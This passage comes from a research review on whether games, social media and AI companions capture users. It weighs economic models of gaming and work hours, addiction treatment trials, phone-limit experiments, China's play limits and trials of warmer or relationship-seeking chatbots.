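where N is hours of work and s is computing's share of leisure, which averaged 7.8% over the period. The parameter ε, estimated at 1.19, measures how strongly total leisure responds to the value of time, and J is the percentage by which work falls when pay falls by 1%. Aguiar and colleagues take J to be 0.86, based on earlier research on wages. The improvement of 38% therefore raises the value of leisure by 0.078 / 1.19 × 38%, or about 2.5%, and lowers working hours by 0.86 × 2.5%, or about 2.2%.

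For men working 38 hours a week, that is about 50 minutes. It is nearly half of the 4.5% fall in young men's working hours in the diaries, and nearly three quarters of the difference between that fall and the fall among men aged 31 to 55.

The 2.2% is the model's prediction. Aguiar and colleagues did not observe anyone working less because a game had improved. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 0.4% to 4%, and other plausible parameter values move the central estimate to between 1.5% and 5.2%. In the diaries, the decline the model is supposed to explain could be due to chance, although a larger government survey confirms that young men's hours fell.

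The method can attribute a fall in work mostly to causes other than games. In the worst of the recession, young men's hours dropped by about 10%, and the method attributed only about a tenth of that drop to better technology.

### What a second improvement of the same size would do

The formula implies that an improvement has a larger effect when it applies to a larger share of leisure. Computing rose from 3.3 of 61.0 weekly leisure hours to 5.9 of 63.3. If the value of time stays the same, an improvement of 38% on the logarithmic scale multiplies computing time by about 1.5. This adds about an hour and a half a week when computing time starts at 3.3 hours, and almost three hours when it starts at 5.9.

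| | Share in 2004–07 | Average share used in the paper | Share in 2014–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing's share of leisure | 5.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Fall in working hours from the same improvement | 1.5% | 2.2% | 2.6% |

The same improvement would thus have up to about 1.7 times as much effect at the later share as at the earlier one. The increase over the published 2.2% is only about a fifth, because the paper already used an average share. The true multiple is probably below 1.7 because, as people shift time to an activity that stays rewarding for many hours, leisure as a whole becomes more responsive, and the formula divides by that responsiveness.

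This extrapolation assumes that young men still respond to free time and pay as they did in 2004–17, that they can choose to work less, and that they have another way to cover their living costs. It also assumes that the improvement applies to all recreational computing. A generated world that improved only games would affect a smaller share of leisure, and one that people used instead of existing games might add little to total computing time. The calculation gives a rough scale for the effect and does not forecast how good generated worlds will become.

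### Why the model can't detect capture

The model leaves out habit, which limits what it can show about harm. It assumes that how much someone played last month has no effect on how much he wants to play today. Aguiar and colleagues call the role of habit an interesting question that their data can't answer, since each person kept a diary for only one day. They do suggest that men who lose their jobs in a recession could fill the time with games, develop a taste or skill for them, and be less willing to work when jobs return. A temporary shock would then have a lasting effect, and that kind of harm would be hard to reverse.

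The model also counts better games as a gain to the player. Suppose a company adds a daily reward for logging in, and players spend an extra 20 minutes a day on the game and regret it. The diaries would show the extra time, but nothing in the data would show the regret, so the method would record an improvement in technology that made the players better off. The play logs give a reason to doubt that hours measure value so directly, because a satisfying session barely raised the chance of playing the next day.

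Price data provide a partial check on the diary estimate. After adjustment for quality, the prices of computers and games fell by about 13% a year relative to other prices. From this, Aguiar and colleagues calculate that leisure technology improved by 3.6% a year, roughly similar to the 2.9% a year they attribute to technology in the diary data. (The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because the diary figure also depends on η.) So the products did get better or cheaper, but the prices don't show how much of the extra time came from better graphics and online play, and how much from features that make it harder to stop.

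The results for other groups raise further doubt. Everyone could buy the same consoles, yet the estimated improvement is large for young men and young women, almost zero for older women, and slightly negative for older men. The figure for older men could be due to chance, and game makers may have designed mostly for the young. But the model treats any general shift in taste as a change in technology, so the pattern could equally mean that gaming became more normal for people in their twenties.

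### Weaker demand for workers, and parents who pay the bills

The main rival explanation is that employers' demand for young men fell first, which left young men more time to play. Abraham and Kearney (2020) reviewed possible causes of the 3.8-percentage-point fall between 1999 and 2018 in the share of Americans aged 16 and over who had jobs. They attributed 0.92 points to competition from Chinese imports and 0.43 to industrial robots, but gave no number for changes in leisure options, calling the effect unclear. They considered the gaming hypothesis provocative and thought it deserved more study, as did changing social norms and the growing number of young men living with their parents.

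Their review doesn't refute the gaming estimate. Imports and robots together explain only about a third of the decline, and a 2% fall in working hours among men in their twenties would barely change a figure for the whole adult population. But the evidence for imports and robots comes from comparing places with more and less exposure to them, while the evidence for games comes from a model.

Baker, an economist who writes the blog *Beat the Press*, pointed out that employment had fallen even more sharply among less-educated women, and nobody attributes that fall to games. This suggests that something other than games reduced employment among less-educated people. The argument is weaker for young people in general, because the annual hours worked by women aged 21 to 30 fell by only 2.2% between 2000 and 2017, compared with 10.9% for men of that age.

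The most detailed challenge, a preliminary draft by Kimbrough (2019) titled *Xboxes and Ex-workers*, uses the same diaries. Kimbrough reasoned that if games were drawing men out of work, those who had just left a job should play a lot. The survey can identify these men because participants had reported their employment status two to five months earlier. Employed men in their twenties played for an average of 3.0 hours a week. Men who had recently left work averaged 4.1 to 5.5 hours, depending on whether they were studying, looking for a job or doing neither, and these differences from employed men could be due to chance. Men who had been out of the labor force for longer averaged 10.4 hours.

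This counts against the idea that many men quit in order to play. It is weaker evidence against the model, because a small number of men on the margin could produce the model's whole effect and the groups of recent leavers were small. The 10.4 hours could also mean either that men play more the longer they are out of work, as the habit explanation would predict, or that those who play little find new jobs sooner. Only a study that follows the same men over time could distinguish these explanations.

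Kimbrough also found that gaming increased mostly among men living with their parents. In 2004–06, men in their twenties played about two hours a week whether or not they lived with their parents. By 2015–17, those living with their parents played over six hours a week, while the others played under three. According to Chicago Booth's *Video Killed the Radio Star*, the share of nonemployed young men living with a parent or close relative rose from about 46% in 2000 to 67% in 2015. Kimbrough suggests that it became more acceptable for men in their early twenties to live at home and play games.

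Better games may reduce work much more among young men whose families support them. A man who has to pay rent can't work much less when games improve, but one whose parents pay it can.

Some young men play far more than the average. Marginal Revolution's *Labor Force Participation and Video Games* (2016) quotes Erik Hurst, one of the four economists behind the gaming estimate, on nonemployed young men with less education. In 2014 they averaged about two hours of gaming a day, but roughly 10% reported playing for six. Each man described only one day, so some of that 10% may not usually play that much.

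### Later tests with television

The arrival of television is a better test of whether entertainment reduces work, because regulators and engineers, not viewers, determined when each area received a signal. Fenton and Koenig (2025), in *Labor Supply and Entertainment Innovations*, linked the spread of American television stations in the mid-twentieth century to people's work histories. The launch of a station lowered people's probability of working by about 0.3 percentage points, mostly because more older people retired. They conclude that new entertainment affects work less than earlier models had suggested.

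That makes the estimate for games look high, because television takes up far more time than games. Even young men in 2014–17 watched it more than twice as long as they used computers for fun. The comparison is loose, though, because the television result is for one station launch, while the gaming result covers a decade of improvements. Aguiar and colleagues also expect leisure technology to matter more when wages grow slowly and many people are nearly indifferent between working and not working.

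In Britain, better television increased employment. Nieto Castro (2025), in *Television and the Labor Supply*, compared more than 40,000 small areas that switched from analog to digital signals at different times. Employment rose mainly because more mothers took part-time jobs while their children were occupied watching more television. So the effect of entertainment on work can depend on who in the household uses it. An AI-generated world that occupied a child for hours might free a parent to earn money but take the child's time from something else.

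Neither study tests games. The Japanese console lotteries could provide a more direct test if researchers compared how much winners and losers worked afterward. Until someone does this, larger claims based on the same idea deserve caution. For example, *A Quantitative Model of Non-Marriage and Fertility* (2026) identifies better leisure technology as the most important cause of declining fertility, but that result also comes from a model.

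### Time use since 2017

In 2025, the latest year covered by the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), Americans aged 15 and over spent an average of 37 minutes a day on games and leisure computing, up from 25 minutes in 2015. PPC Land's *VAB finds video holds 51% of US leisure time* divides the 37 minutes into 24 of games and 13 of other computer use.

| Group, 2025 | Games and leisure computing per day |
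|---|---|
| Men | 48 minutes |
| Women | 28 minutes |
| Ages 15–19 | 92 minutes |
| Ages 20–24 | 65 minutes |
| Ages 25–34 | 55 minutes |
| Ages 35–44 | 26 minutes |

Men had averaged 42 minutes in 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time spent in leisure and sports activities for the civilian population*. The Star's *How video games are shaping a generation of boys* (2025) reported that no activity in the survey has grown more among boys and young men than games. The published tables don't break down age groups by sex, so they can't be used to update the figure of 5.9 hours a week for men in their twenties. The 2025 survey also has no diaries for six weeks in the fall because of a government shutdown.

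Socializing fell from 41 to 35 minutes a day over the same decade, and the share of people who did any on a given day fell from 38% to 30%. Average screen time rose as socializing fell, but this doesn't show that one replaced the other. The pandemic disrupted social habits during that period, and the survey records only the main activity at any moment, so it misses much of the conversation that happens during a game.

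Gaming time has not risen everywhere. In the German insurer's surveys of adolescents who game at least weekly, average play was slightly lower in 2025 than in 2019. The American averages aren't directly comparable because they include people who never play. They would rise if more people took up games, even if each player's hours stayed the same.

AI could also increase playing time by giving people more free time, even if games don't improve. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, used browsing records from more than 200,000 American households and a version of the leisure demand system. They estimate that adopting ChatGPT greatly increased leisure browsing on home computers, while time on productive tasks such as education and job searches stayed the same. They infer that people got more done in the same time and took some of the benefit as leisure.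 The records leave out phones and everything people do offline, so some of the added browsing may have replaced other leisure. If the free time is real, young men's Engel curve implies that they would spend a disproportionate share of it on games and other recreational computing, even before generated worlds make these more attractive.

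## Trials of treatment, abstinence and time limits

Attempts to reduce gaming and phone use bear on the third claim, that the harm is hard to reverse. They are more informative here than the time diaries, which can't show whether heavy play creates a habit that is hard to break. Clinicians have treated people with gaming disorder, economists have paid people to use their phones less, and the Chinese government has restricted the play of everyone under 18.

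### Fifteen weeks of therapy

In 2019 the psychologist Klaus Wölfling and colleagues published a trial of cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice the thoughts and situations that lead to a behavior and respond to them differently. They recruited 143 men, with an average age of 26, at clinics in Germany and Austria (Psychiatric News, *CBT Program Reduces Addictive Internet Behaviors in Men, Study Finds*, 2019). Of these, 82 had trouble with online games, nine with offline games, and 52 with pornography or internet use in general. The researchers randomly assigned 72 men to start treatment at once, with 15 weekly group sessions and eight individual ones, and the other 71 to wait 15 weeks before starting.

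After those 15 weeks, 69% of the treated men were in remission, compared with 24% of those on the waiting list. Treatment therefore led to about 45 additional remissions per 100 men by that point. The treated men also spent less time online, had fewer symptoms of depression and functioned better socially.

To enter the trial, a man had to score above 13 on a questionnaire, and to count as recovered he had to score below 7, according to The Hospitalist. Remission therefore required a large change in score, whereas in the German surveys of adolescents a change of one point could be enough. Still, nearly a quarter of the men on the waiting list improved this much without the therapy, perhaps because people tend to seek help when their problems are at their worst.

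The waiting list may make the therapy look better than it is, because men who know that help is coming may put off changing. Average scores in the treatment group stayed low through follow-up, which lasted six months according to The Carlat Report. But the men on the waiting list started treatment after 15 weeks, so the trial had no untreated group for judging whether the therapy's effect lasted beyond that point.

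The patients were also a selected group, because the researchers left out women and people with major depression or certain personality disorders, although depression is common among people with gaming disorder. Recruiting 143 men took more than five years, and many of the men were ambivalent about treatment.

### Shorter treatments for younger people

*Relapse prevention therapy for internet gaming disorder* (André, Kapetanovic and colleagues, 2023) tested five to seven individual sessions of cognitive behavioral therapy on patients aged 13 to 18 at Swedish psychiatric clinics. Of the 102 patients analyzed, 47 received the therapy and 55 received usual care, mostly counseling or medication for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). On a symptom scale from 7 to 35, scores fell by 9.9 points with the therapy and by 5.1 with usual care. The share of patients in the most severe category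 fell from 51% to 11% with the therapy, and from 35% to 18% with usual care.

The treated patients started with worse symptoms, which left them more room to improve. Adjusting for this reduces the therapy's advantage from 4.9 points to 3.5. Six treated patients dropped out, and the analysis leaves out about ten more people who never completed the follow-up. The follow-up came three months after the start, but the questionnaire asks about the previous six months, so patients who took the question literally would have partly described how they were before treatment.

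Brief programs can lose their advantage quickly. *Preliminary Outcomes of a Five-Session Motivation-Centered Program for Internet Gaming Disorder* reports a trial of 63 Chinese college students, 30% of whom provided no usable follow-up data. Among the remaining 44, symptom scores fell 5.2 points more in the program group than in a group that received only information. A month later the difference was 1.7 points, which could be due to chance.

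In a much larger trial in German schools, the benefit took months to appear. In *Cognitive Behavioral Therapy vs Media Literacy for Prevention of Gaming Disorder*, Lindenberg, Kewitz and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,793 students to four sessions based on CBT or four on media literacy, which covered subjects such as privacy settings and cyberbullying. The table shows the average symptom scores of the 205 students who already had at least two symptoms of gaming disorder or of another internet use disorder.

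| Time | CBT-based sessions | Media literacy |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| 1 month | 20.3 | 18.5 |
| 4 months | 16.3 | 19.0 |
| 12 months | 14.7 | 17.7 |

Skills such as handling boredom or a bad mood may take practice, which would explain the delay. But the programs did not differ significantly on three other questionnaires on gaming and internet use, or on measures of depression, well-being and quality of life. Between 22% and 24% of students in the full sample were missing at 12 months. Most of the improvement occurred in both groups, and some of it might have happened without treatment, because students picked for high scores usually score lower the next time. The trial had no untreated group to show how much.

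For the other 1,588 students, neither program made a noticeable difference. This is not surprising, since most of them had little to recover from.

### Pooled results and the missing second year

Balhara, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026), in *Therapeutic Interventions Targeted at Problematic Use of Digital Technology*, reviewed 125 studies of treatment for overuse of games, phones and the internet. Psychological treatment for gaming disorder had a large average effect, about one standard deviation, but results differed widely between studies. For several conditions, small studies tended to report larger effects. This often happens when small trials with disappointing results go unpublished, so the true effects may be smaller.

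Treatment without drugs seems to help young adults more than adolescents. Nagata and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Ock and colleagues in which it reduced symptoms by 1.14 SD in young adults and 0.45 SD in adolescents. They also cite a meta-analysis by Harpas and colleagues in which CBT worked no better than other approaches. If that is right, much of the benefit may come from what most treatments share, such as regular appointments and a decision to change.

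The evidence on relapse is thin. In Harpas and colleagues' analysis, adolescents' improvement was still significant after three months. In another of the meta-analyses, on internet addiction, the benefit was largest right after treatment, shrank a month later, and partly returned at three and six months. Different studies probably contributed to the results at each time point, so the pattern may not show how any one group of patients fared over time.

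The longest follow-ups in the trials described here lasted 12 months, which is short for a condition that can return. One was in the German schools. Another was in a trial of family therapy that Balhara and colleagues include, where the therapy still outperformed usual care after a year. Longer trials are hard to run because researchers need a comparison group for as long as they follow the patients, since gaming disorder often passes without treatment.

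Reviewers generally rate this evidence as weak. *Interventions for Digital Addiction*, a review of meta-analyses, graded 19 of 21 pooled results as weak evidence and the other two as not significant. *A flexible module-based cognitive behavioral therapy for gaming disorder* (Arvidson, Hofstedt and Söderpalm Gordh, 2025) counts only a handful of randomized trials for gaming disorder specifically, few of which include adults. Treatment probably helps many people for some months, but nobody knows how many are still well three years later.

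### Separating habit from self-control

Treatment trials enroll people with serious problems, so they provide little evidence about milder overuse. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) studied about 2,000 American adults recruited through Facebook and Instagram ads. An app on each person's phone recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

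These economists define addiction as habit formation combined with a self-control problem. Habit formation means that using something today increases the desire to use it tomorrow, and a self-control problem means using it more than one would have chosen in advance. Someone can have either without the other. For example, a person learning the piano may form a habit and be glad of it.

To measure habit, the researchers paid a random group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Any reduction that lasted after the payments stopped would indicate habit, because use that depended only on current circumstances would return to normal immediately.

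| Period | Reduction in daily use |
|---|---|
| Three weeks with payments | 56 minutes |
| Next three weeks | 19 minutes |
| Three weeks after that | 12 minutes |

About two thirds of the reduction in use disappeared within three weeks of the last payment. The rest faded more slowly, and use did not fully return to its earlier level.

To measure self-control problems, the researchers gave another random group a tool for setting daily limits on each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, and in most cases people could not override a limit. Limits were optional, and someone who always used their phone as much as they intended would have no reason to set one. Yet 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them to the end, and the group's average use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. On average, people would have given up $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks.

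The 22 minutes understates the long-run effect, because using less today also weakens the habit. In a simplified version of the model, daily use u depends on a stock of habit s, which past use builds up:

u<sub>t</sub> = a + ζ s<sub>t</sub>

s<sub>t+1</sub> = ρ (s<sub>t</sub> + u<sub>t</sub>)

Here a is the use that does not depend on habit, ζ is how strongly habit increases use, and ρ is how much of the habit survives from one three-week period to the next. The payments cut use by 56 minutes, so the model predicts a reduction of ρζ × 56 in the next period. The actual reduction was 19 minutes, which gives ρζ ≈ 0.34. In the period after that, the predicted reduction is (ρ + ρζ) × 19. The actual figure was 12 minutes, which gives ρ ≈ 0.29. If a permanent change directly removes 22 minutes of use, the total reduction eventually reaches

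22 / (1 − ρζ / (1 − ρ)) ≈ 42 minutes

Allcott and colleagues attribute 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use, to self-control problems. This estimate comes from their full model, which also accounts for how far people anticipate their own habits.

According to a policy brief by the same economists, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, self-control problems added less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants, more than 100 minutes for 13%, and an amount in between for the rest.

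The 31% estimate depends on the model's assumptions and comes from people who chose to join a study of phone use. The researchers also guided participants through setting limits, and expect that only offering the tool would have had less effect. However, when they weighted the sample to resemble the American population, the estimated effect of self-control problems increased.

This study provides some of the best evidence that people use digital products more than they would choose to. It doesn't show that engagement optimization is responsible, because nobody received a less optimized version of the apps for comparison. People also eat more than they intend to, without an algorithm adjusting their food. The study did not cover games, and in its opening survey fewer people said they played games too much or too little than said the same about using social media, perhaps partly because some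 of them never play.

### Does life improve when people stop?

Several of these experiments also measured well-being. In the largest, Allcott, Stroud, Tucker and their coauthors (2025) studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 American election (sample sizes from NDTV). They paid about 27% to deactivate their accounts for six weeks. The rest deactivated for only the first week, so the comparison measures the effect of five additional weeks away.

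| What people did | Time with reduced or no use | Gain in well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Used social media less for payment | 3 weeks | 0.09 SD |
| Set their own limits | Up to 6 weeks | 0.04 SD (could be chance) |
| Left Facebook, earlier study | 4 weeks | 0.09 SD |
| Left Facebook before the election | 5 additional weeks | 0.06 SD |
| Left Instagram before the election | 5 additional weeks | 0.04 SD |

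The studies used different questionnaires, so the small differences between rows mean little, but all the gains are modest. Even a gain of 0.09 SD would move someone from the middle of the population only to about the 54th percentile. Northeastern University's *Taking a break from Facebook and Instagram can boost emotional well-being* reports that the gains before the election were 15% to 22% as large as those from an average psychological intervention. The gains from leaving Facebook were mainly among people over 35, and those from leaving Instagram were mainly among women under 25, though the researchers had not planned these comparisons. Leaving social media may also help more than usual in the weeks before a bitter election.

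People who were paid to reduce their social media use reported better concentration and less distraction, but no significant change in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. Both the payments and the time limits reduced behavior such as losing sleep to the phone or using it for longer than intended.

Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs the average American user $4.62 every three weeks, which is about $80 a year, or $20.3 billion across the country. They also cite estimates that each major platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its users. So people can spend more time on a product than they want to and still be better off overall for having it.

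Giving up games may not have the same effect. Winners of the Japanese console lotteries felt better than losers, so taking games away from ordinary players might make them feel worse. There is little evidence on abstinence for people with gaming problems. Balhara and colleagues include a study in which most participants improved meaningfully after a short period without games, but it was not randomized, so the participants might have improved anyway.

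### China's limits on play by minors

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part, but legal time limits also apply to people who would rather keep playing. From November 2019, China required online game companies to limit players under 18 to 90 minutes a day, or three hours on public holidays, and to lock them out from 10 p.m. to 8 a.m. In September 2021 the government tightened the rules, allowing minors to play only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays.

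In *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming…*, Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) used play logs from Unity to check whether heavy play fell. Many developers use Unity's software to build games, mostly for phones. The logs for the 2019 rule contain seven billion hours of play by about 2.5 billion player profiles. This exceeds China's population, so many players must have had more than one profile. The researchers counted a profile as playing heavily if it was active for more than four hours a day, six days a week.

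| | Heavy play, 11 weeks before | Heavy play, 11 weeks after | Average weekly play, before | Average weekly play, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 rule | 0.77% | 0.88% | 1.64 hours | 1.76 hours |
| 2021 rule | 0.44% | 0.59% | 1.29 hours | 1.51 hours |

Play rose after both rules took effect, but heavy play rose by more in Russia, Poland, Sweden and other countries over the same weeks in 2019 and 2020, so the increase doesn't mean the rules backfired. The researchers also followed 10,000 individual profiles through the 2019 change and found no fall in play.

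The logs don't record players' ages. Tencent, a large Chinese game company, reported that minors accounted for only 6.4% of the time people spent on its games in China in September 2020. If minors made up the same share of heavy play in the Unity data and the 2019 rule had stopped all of them, heavy play would have fallen from 0.77% to 0.72%, much less than its normal variation from week to week. Zendle and colleagues had decided in advance that only a twofold change in the odds would matter in practice. A rule that stopped all heavy play by minors could have halved the total only if minors had accounted for about half of it. Tencent's figure dates from after the rule, so the minors' share may have been higher before, but it probably wasn't close to half.

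Zendle and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on players' ages, but still consider an ineffective policy the most plausible explanation. Their guess is reasonable, because minors can borrow an adult's account or disguise their location, and small companies may not check ages. But the logs would probably have looked much the same if the rule had worked. They also come mainly from small companies' games, where enforcement is likely to be weakest. Minors could have played Tencent's games less and switched to these smaller companies' games.

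From 2011 to 2021, South Korea barred players under 16 from online games after midnight. Zendle and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that the ban did not reduce playing time, but the analysis relied on players' own reports.

### Who recovers, and what stays lost

Symptoms can improve within weeks. In Wölfling's trial, most of the improvement had come by the middle of treatment, and the phone users cut their time by more than a third while they were paid to. Keeping the improvement is harder. Much of the phone users' old habit returned when the payments stopped, whereas the self-set limits, which stayed in place, lost little of their effect over 12 weeks. For ordinary overuse, the damage to self-control doesn't look permanent, but many people seem to need continuing help while the product stays on their phone.

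People who want to change often benefit most. Allcott and colleagues found that both payments and limits did more for people who wanted to cut down and who had more symptoms of addiction at the start. This is encouraging for anyone who regrets their use. But we can infer little from it about a fifteen-year-old who plays all night and sees no problem with it, and the Chinese logs can't supply the missing evidence.

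None of these studies shows whether people regained what they had lost. Wölfling's patients reported better social functioning, but a symptom score can return to normal within 15 weeks, while making up for a failed school year, a lost job or a neglected friendship may take years or prove impossible. A boy who leaves school at 16 because of gaming and recovers at 18 would count as a success in any of these trials. Nagata and colleagues note that playing less does not always improve grades or social life, and that trials measure these less consistently than symptoms.

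The experiments also don't show what would happen if everyone cut down together. A person who quits Facebook on their own loses touch with friends who stay, and a teenager who stops playing may lose the place where his friends meet. If the whole group stopped, they could meet somewhere else, so the benefits might be larger than those the experiments measured. China's rules applied to a whole generation at once and could in principle have tested this, but the pandemic closed schools and kept friends apart within months of the first rule.

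## Studies of people using AI companions, role-play and generated worlds

Many people already use chatbots for company, advice and role-play. A chatbot, like a generated world, produces its material as the person uses it, so studies of chatbot users are the closest direct evidence on how generated worlds might affect people. However, most of these studies lasted only weeks, and almost all are about conversation.

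### How many people use AI for company

Survey figures on AI companionship range from 4% to about three quarters, mostly because each survey counts something different. A Pew Research Center survey asked Americans separately about emotional support and company (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI as a secret confidant*). Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) counted any social interaction with a language model. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*) asked British adults about the past year before starting a trial. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026, *Living with AI Companions*) cite a national survey of American teenagers. The newest figures come from a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, reported in November (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young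 People Feel About AI Companions*).

| Who answered | What counted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | Using chatbots for company | 4% | O'Sullivan |
| US adults | Using chatbots for emotional support or advice | 10% (20% of those under 30) | O'Sullivan |
| US adults who use the internet | Social interaction with a language model | 27% | Imagining the Digital Future Center |
| UK adults | Companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year | 33% (4% daily) | Kirk and colleagues |
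| Ages 15–22, 16 countries | Using AI as a companion | 33% | Gault |
| US teenagers | Ever using an AI companion | About 75% | Zhang and colleagues |

In the British figures, a third of adults had done this in the past year, but only one in 25 did it daily. In Gallup's survey, young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. But about 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so even if everyone without one used an AI companion, nearly four in five companion users would still have such a friendship.

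None of these figures measures hours or trouble stopping, so we can't compare them with the 2–4% of people who have gaming disorder.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

In an early experiment, researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu et al., 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of nine conditions, which combined three ways of talking with three kinds of topic. Participants used text, a neutral voice or an "engaging" voice, for which OpenAI's model was instructed to be more responsive and expressive. They talked about anything they liked, a set personal topic such as what they were grateful for, or a set impersonal topic such as the history of technology.

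People used the chatbot for 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 4.4 with text. The change in manner alone went with about 11% more use than the neutral voice. It didn't obviously make people worse off. Among people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, users of either voice ended the month slightly less lonely and less dependent on it than users of text, though these advantages disappeared with longer daily use. This comparison is weaker than a randomized one because the voices also changed how long people talked, so groups matched on time are no longer random.

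People who talked to the chatbot for longer each day finished the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and more prone to compulsive use, and they socialized less with other people. These associations held after adjustment for each person's starting scores, and the association with dependence was the strongest. But average dependence was low, at about 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week. Even the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, about a quarter of the time that the German adolescents in the insurer's latest survey spent on games.

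Every participant used a chatbot, so the study can't show whether the chatbot caused the slight drop in both loneliness and socializing over the month. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as other possible causes. The researchers assigned the voice and the topic, but participants chose how long to talk beyond the required five minutes, so something else could have affected both their loneliness and their time with the chatbot. For example, someone whose relationship ends in the second week may feel lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT for longer. Adjusting for loneliness on the first day can't account for events that happen later.

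OpenAI also examined ordinary use. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used software to label more than three million conversations for signs such as loneliness, dependence and affection, without anyone reading them. They compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's voice feature with "power users", who had ranked among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. Most people's conversations were neutral or practical, and a small number of users produced a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. In a survey with 4,076 responses, power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority of either group did.

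Comparing the two studies shows how misleading ordinary usage data can be. In a preliminary sample of about 400,000 conversations, most emotional signs were three to ten times as common in speech as in text, which might suggest that voice makes people attached. Yet in the trial, where chance decided who got a voice, voice users were no more dependent. The likeliest explanation is that people who want an emotional conversation choose to speak. (People in the trial also had fixed topics or a daily quota, so their conversations may have been less emotional to begin with.)

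### When people want an AI more but like it less

The trial by Kirk and colleagues addresses capture more directly, because it varied how strongly the chatbot's replies encouraged a relationship with the user. The researchers, most of them at Oxford or the UK government's AI Security Institute, randomly assigned 2,028 adults to one of five versions of the chatbot. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

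To create the versions, the researchers used a steering vector, a list of numbers that shifts a model's internal activity toward some trait. In simplified form,

h′ = h + λv

where h is the model's internal activity while it writes, v is the direction that corresponds to seeking a relationship, and λ is the dose. At λ = +1 the chatbot expressed feelings, claimed life experience and showed personal interest in the user. At λ = −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved as usual. A written instruction to be friendly would have been cruder, and users can talk a chatbot out of its instructions.

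The table compares the relationship-seeking versions (λ above 0) with the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0), on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging users found it | +7.4 |
| How likeable | +5.4 |
| How helpful | +0.2 (could be chance) |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

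Liking, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a moderate dose, λ = 0.5, and the warmest version put people off. The trial tested only five doses, so the location of the peak is approximate. A company that optimized for either liking or attachment would probably stop well short of the most clinging chatbot it could build. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 leading models and estimated that the median one released in 2025 behaved like λ = 0.28, with warmth increasing from year to year.

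People came to like the relationship-seeking versions less over time. They rated them 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding versions in the first session, but only four points more by the twentieth. About half of this change came from lower ratings of the relationship-seeking versions, and the rest from higher ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones. Sadness at the end of conversations increased over the same period. Kirk and colleagues call this a decoupling of wanting from liking, a pattern addiction researchers associate with drugs and gambling.

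I would read "decoupling" cautiously.

The sadness rose for every version, including the coldest, and mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. It rose only slightly more for warmer versions, with the gap between the warmest and the coldest growing by less than four points over the month. Individual trends showed that 23% of people wanted the AI more while liking it less. That share means little by itself, because about a quarter of people would fit the pattern if both trends were unrelated noise. The comparison between groups is more informative. The pattern was about four percentage points more common among people who talked to a relationship-seeking version than among those who talked to a relationship-avoiding one.

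Nobody in the trial chose how often to talk, so "wanting" here means feelings and stated intentions, not time spent talking. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a compatible result from another 28-day trial, in which AI emotional support changed people's later preferences even when they had not chosen it.

Using a warmer chatbot for four weeks had no detectable effect on people's mental health or social lives in the trial. The estimated difference in emotional health was zero, with an interval of ±0.05 SD. Conversation topic had a slightly larger effect, with people who discussed emotional matters ending with emotional health 0.06 SD worse than those who discussed politics.

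Giving the chatbot access to earlier conversations made it no more engaging or likeable, although users clearly noticed. This is weak evidence against Khraishi and colleagues' prediction that personal tuning will greatly increase compulsive use. But remembering earlier conversations is a much weaker kind of tuning than learning what keeps a person in a session.

### Comparisons with people who did not use AI

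The best evidence on what AI use displaces comes from *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026). Zhao, Wang and colleagues paid 625 American ChatGPT users to avoid AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and used a browser extension to block 36 services.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group, about the size of the gain in well-being from leaving Facebook. Two weeks after people could use AI again, the difference was 0.16 SD. The two-week group also saw more people in person, but their mood, general well-being and working hours did not change significantly.

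About 84% of these participants used ChatGPT most often for productivity, so most were not mainly looking for company. Some said that without it they asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues, so the chatbot may have been replacing small exchanges that nobody thought of as social life. If so, a product can displace human contact without being optimized to do so. The effect was larger for people who had held accounts longer, but didn't depend on how many minutes a day they used AI.

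The result has two weaknesses. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group, though adjusting for this gave similar estimates. Participants also knew what they had given up, so they may have made an effort to see people or expected to feel less lonely.

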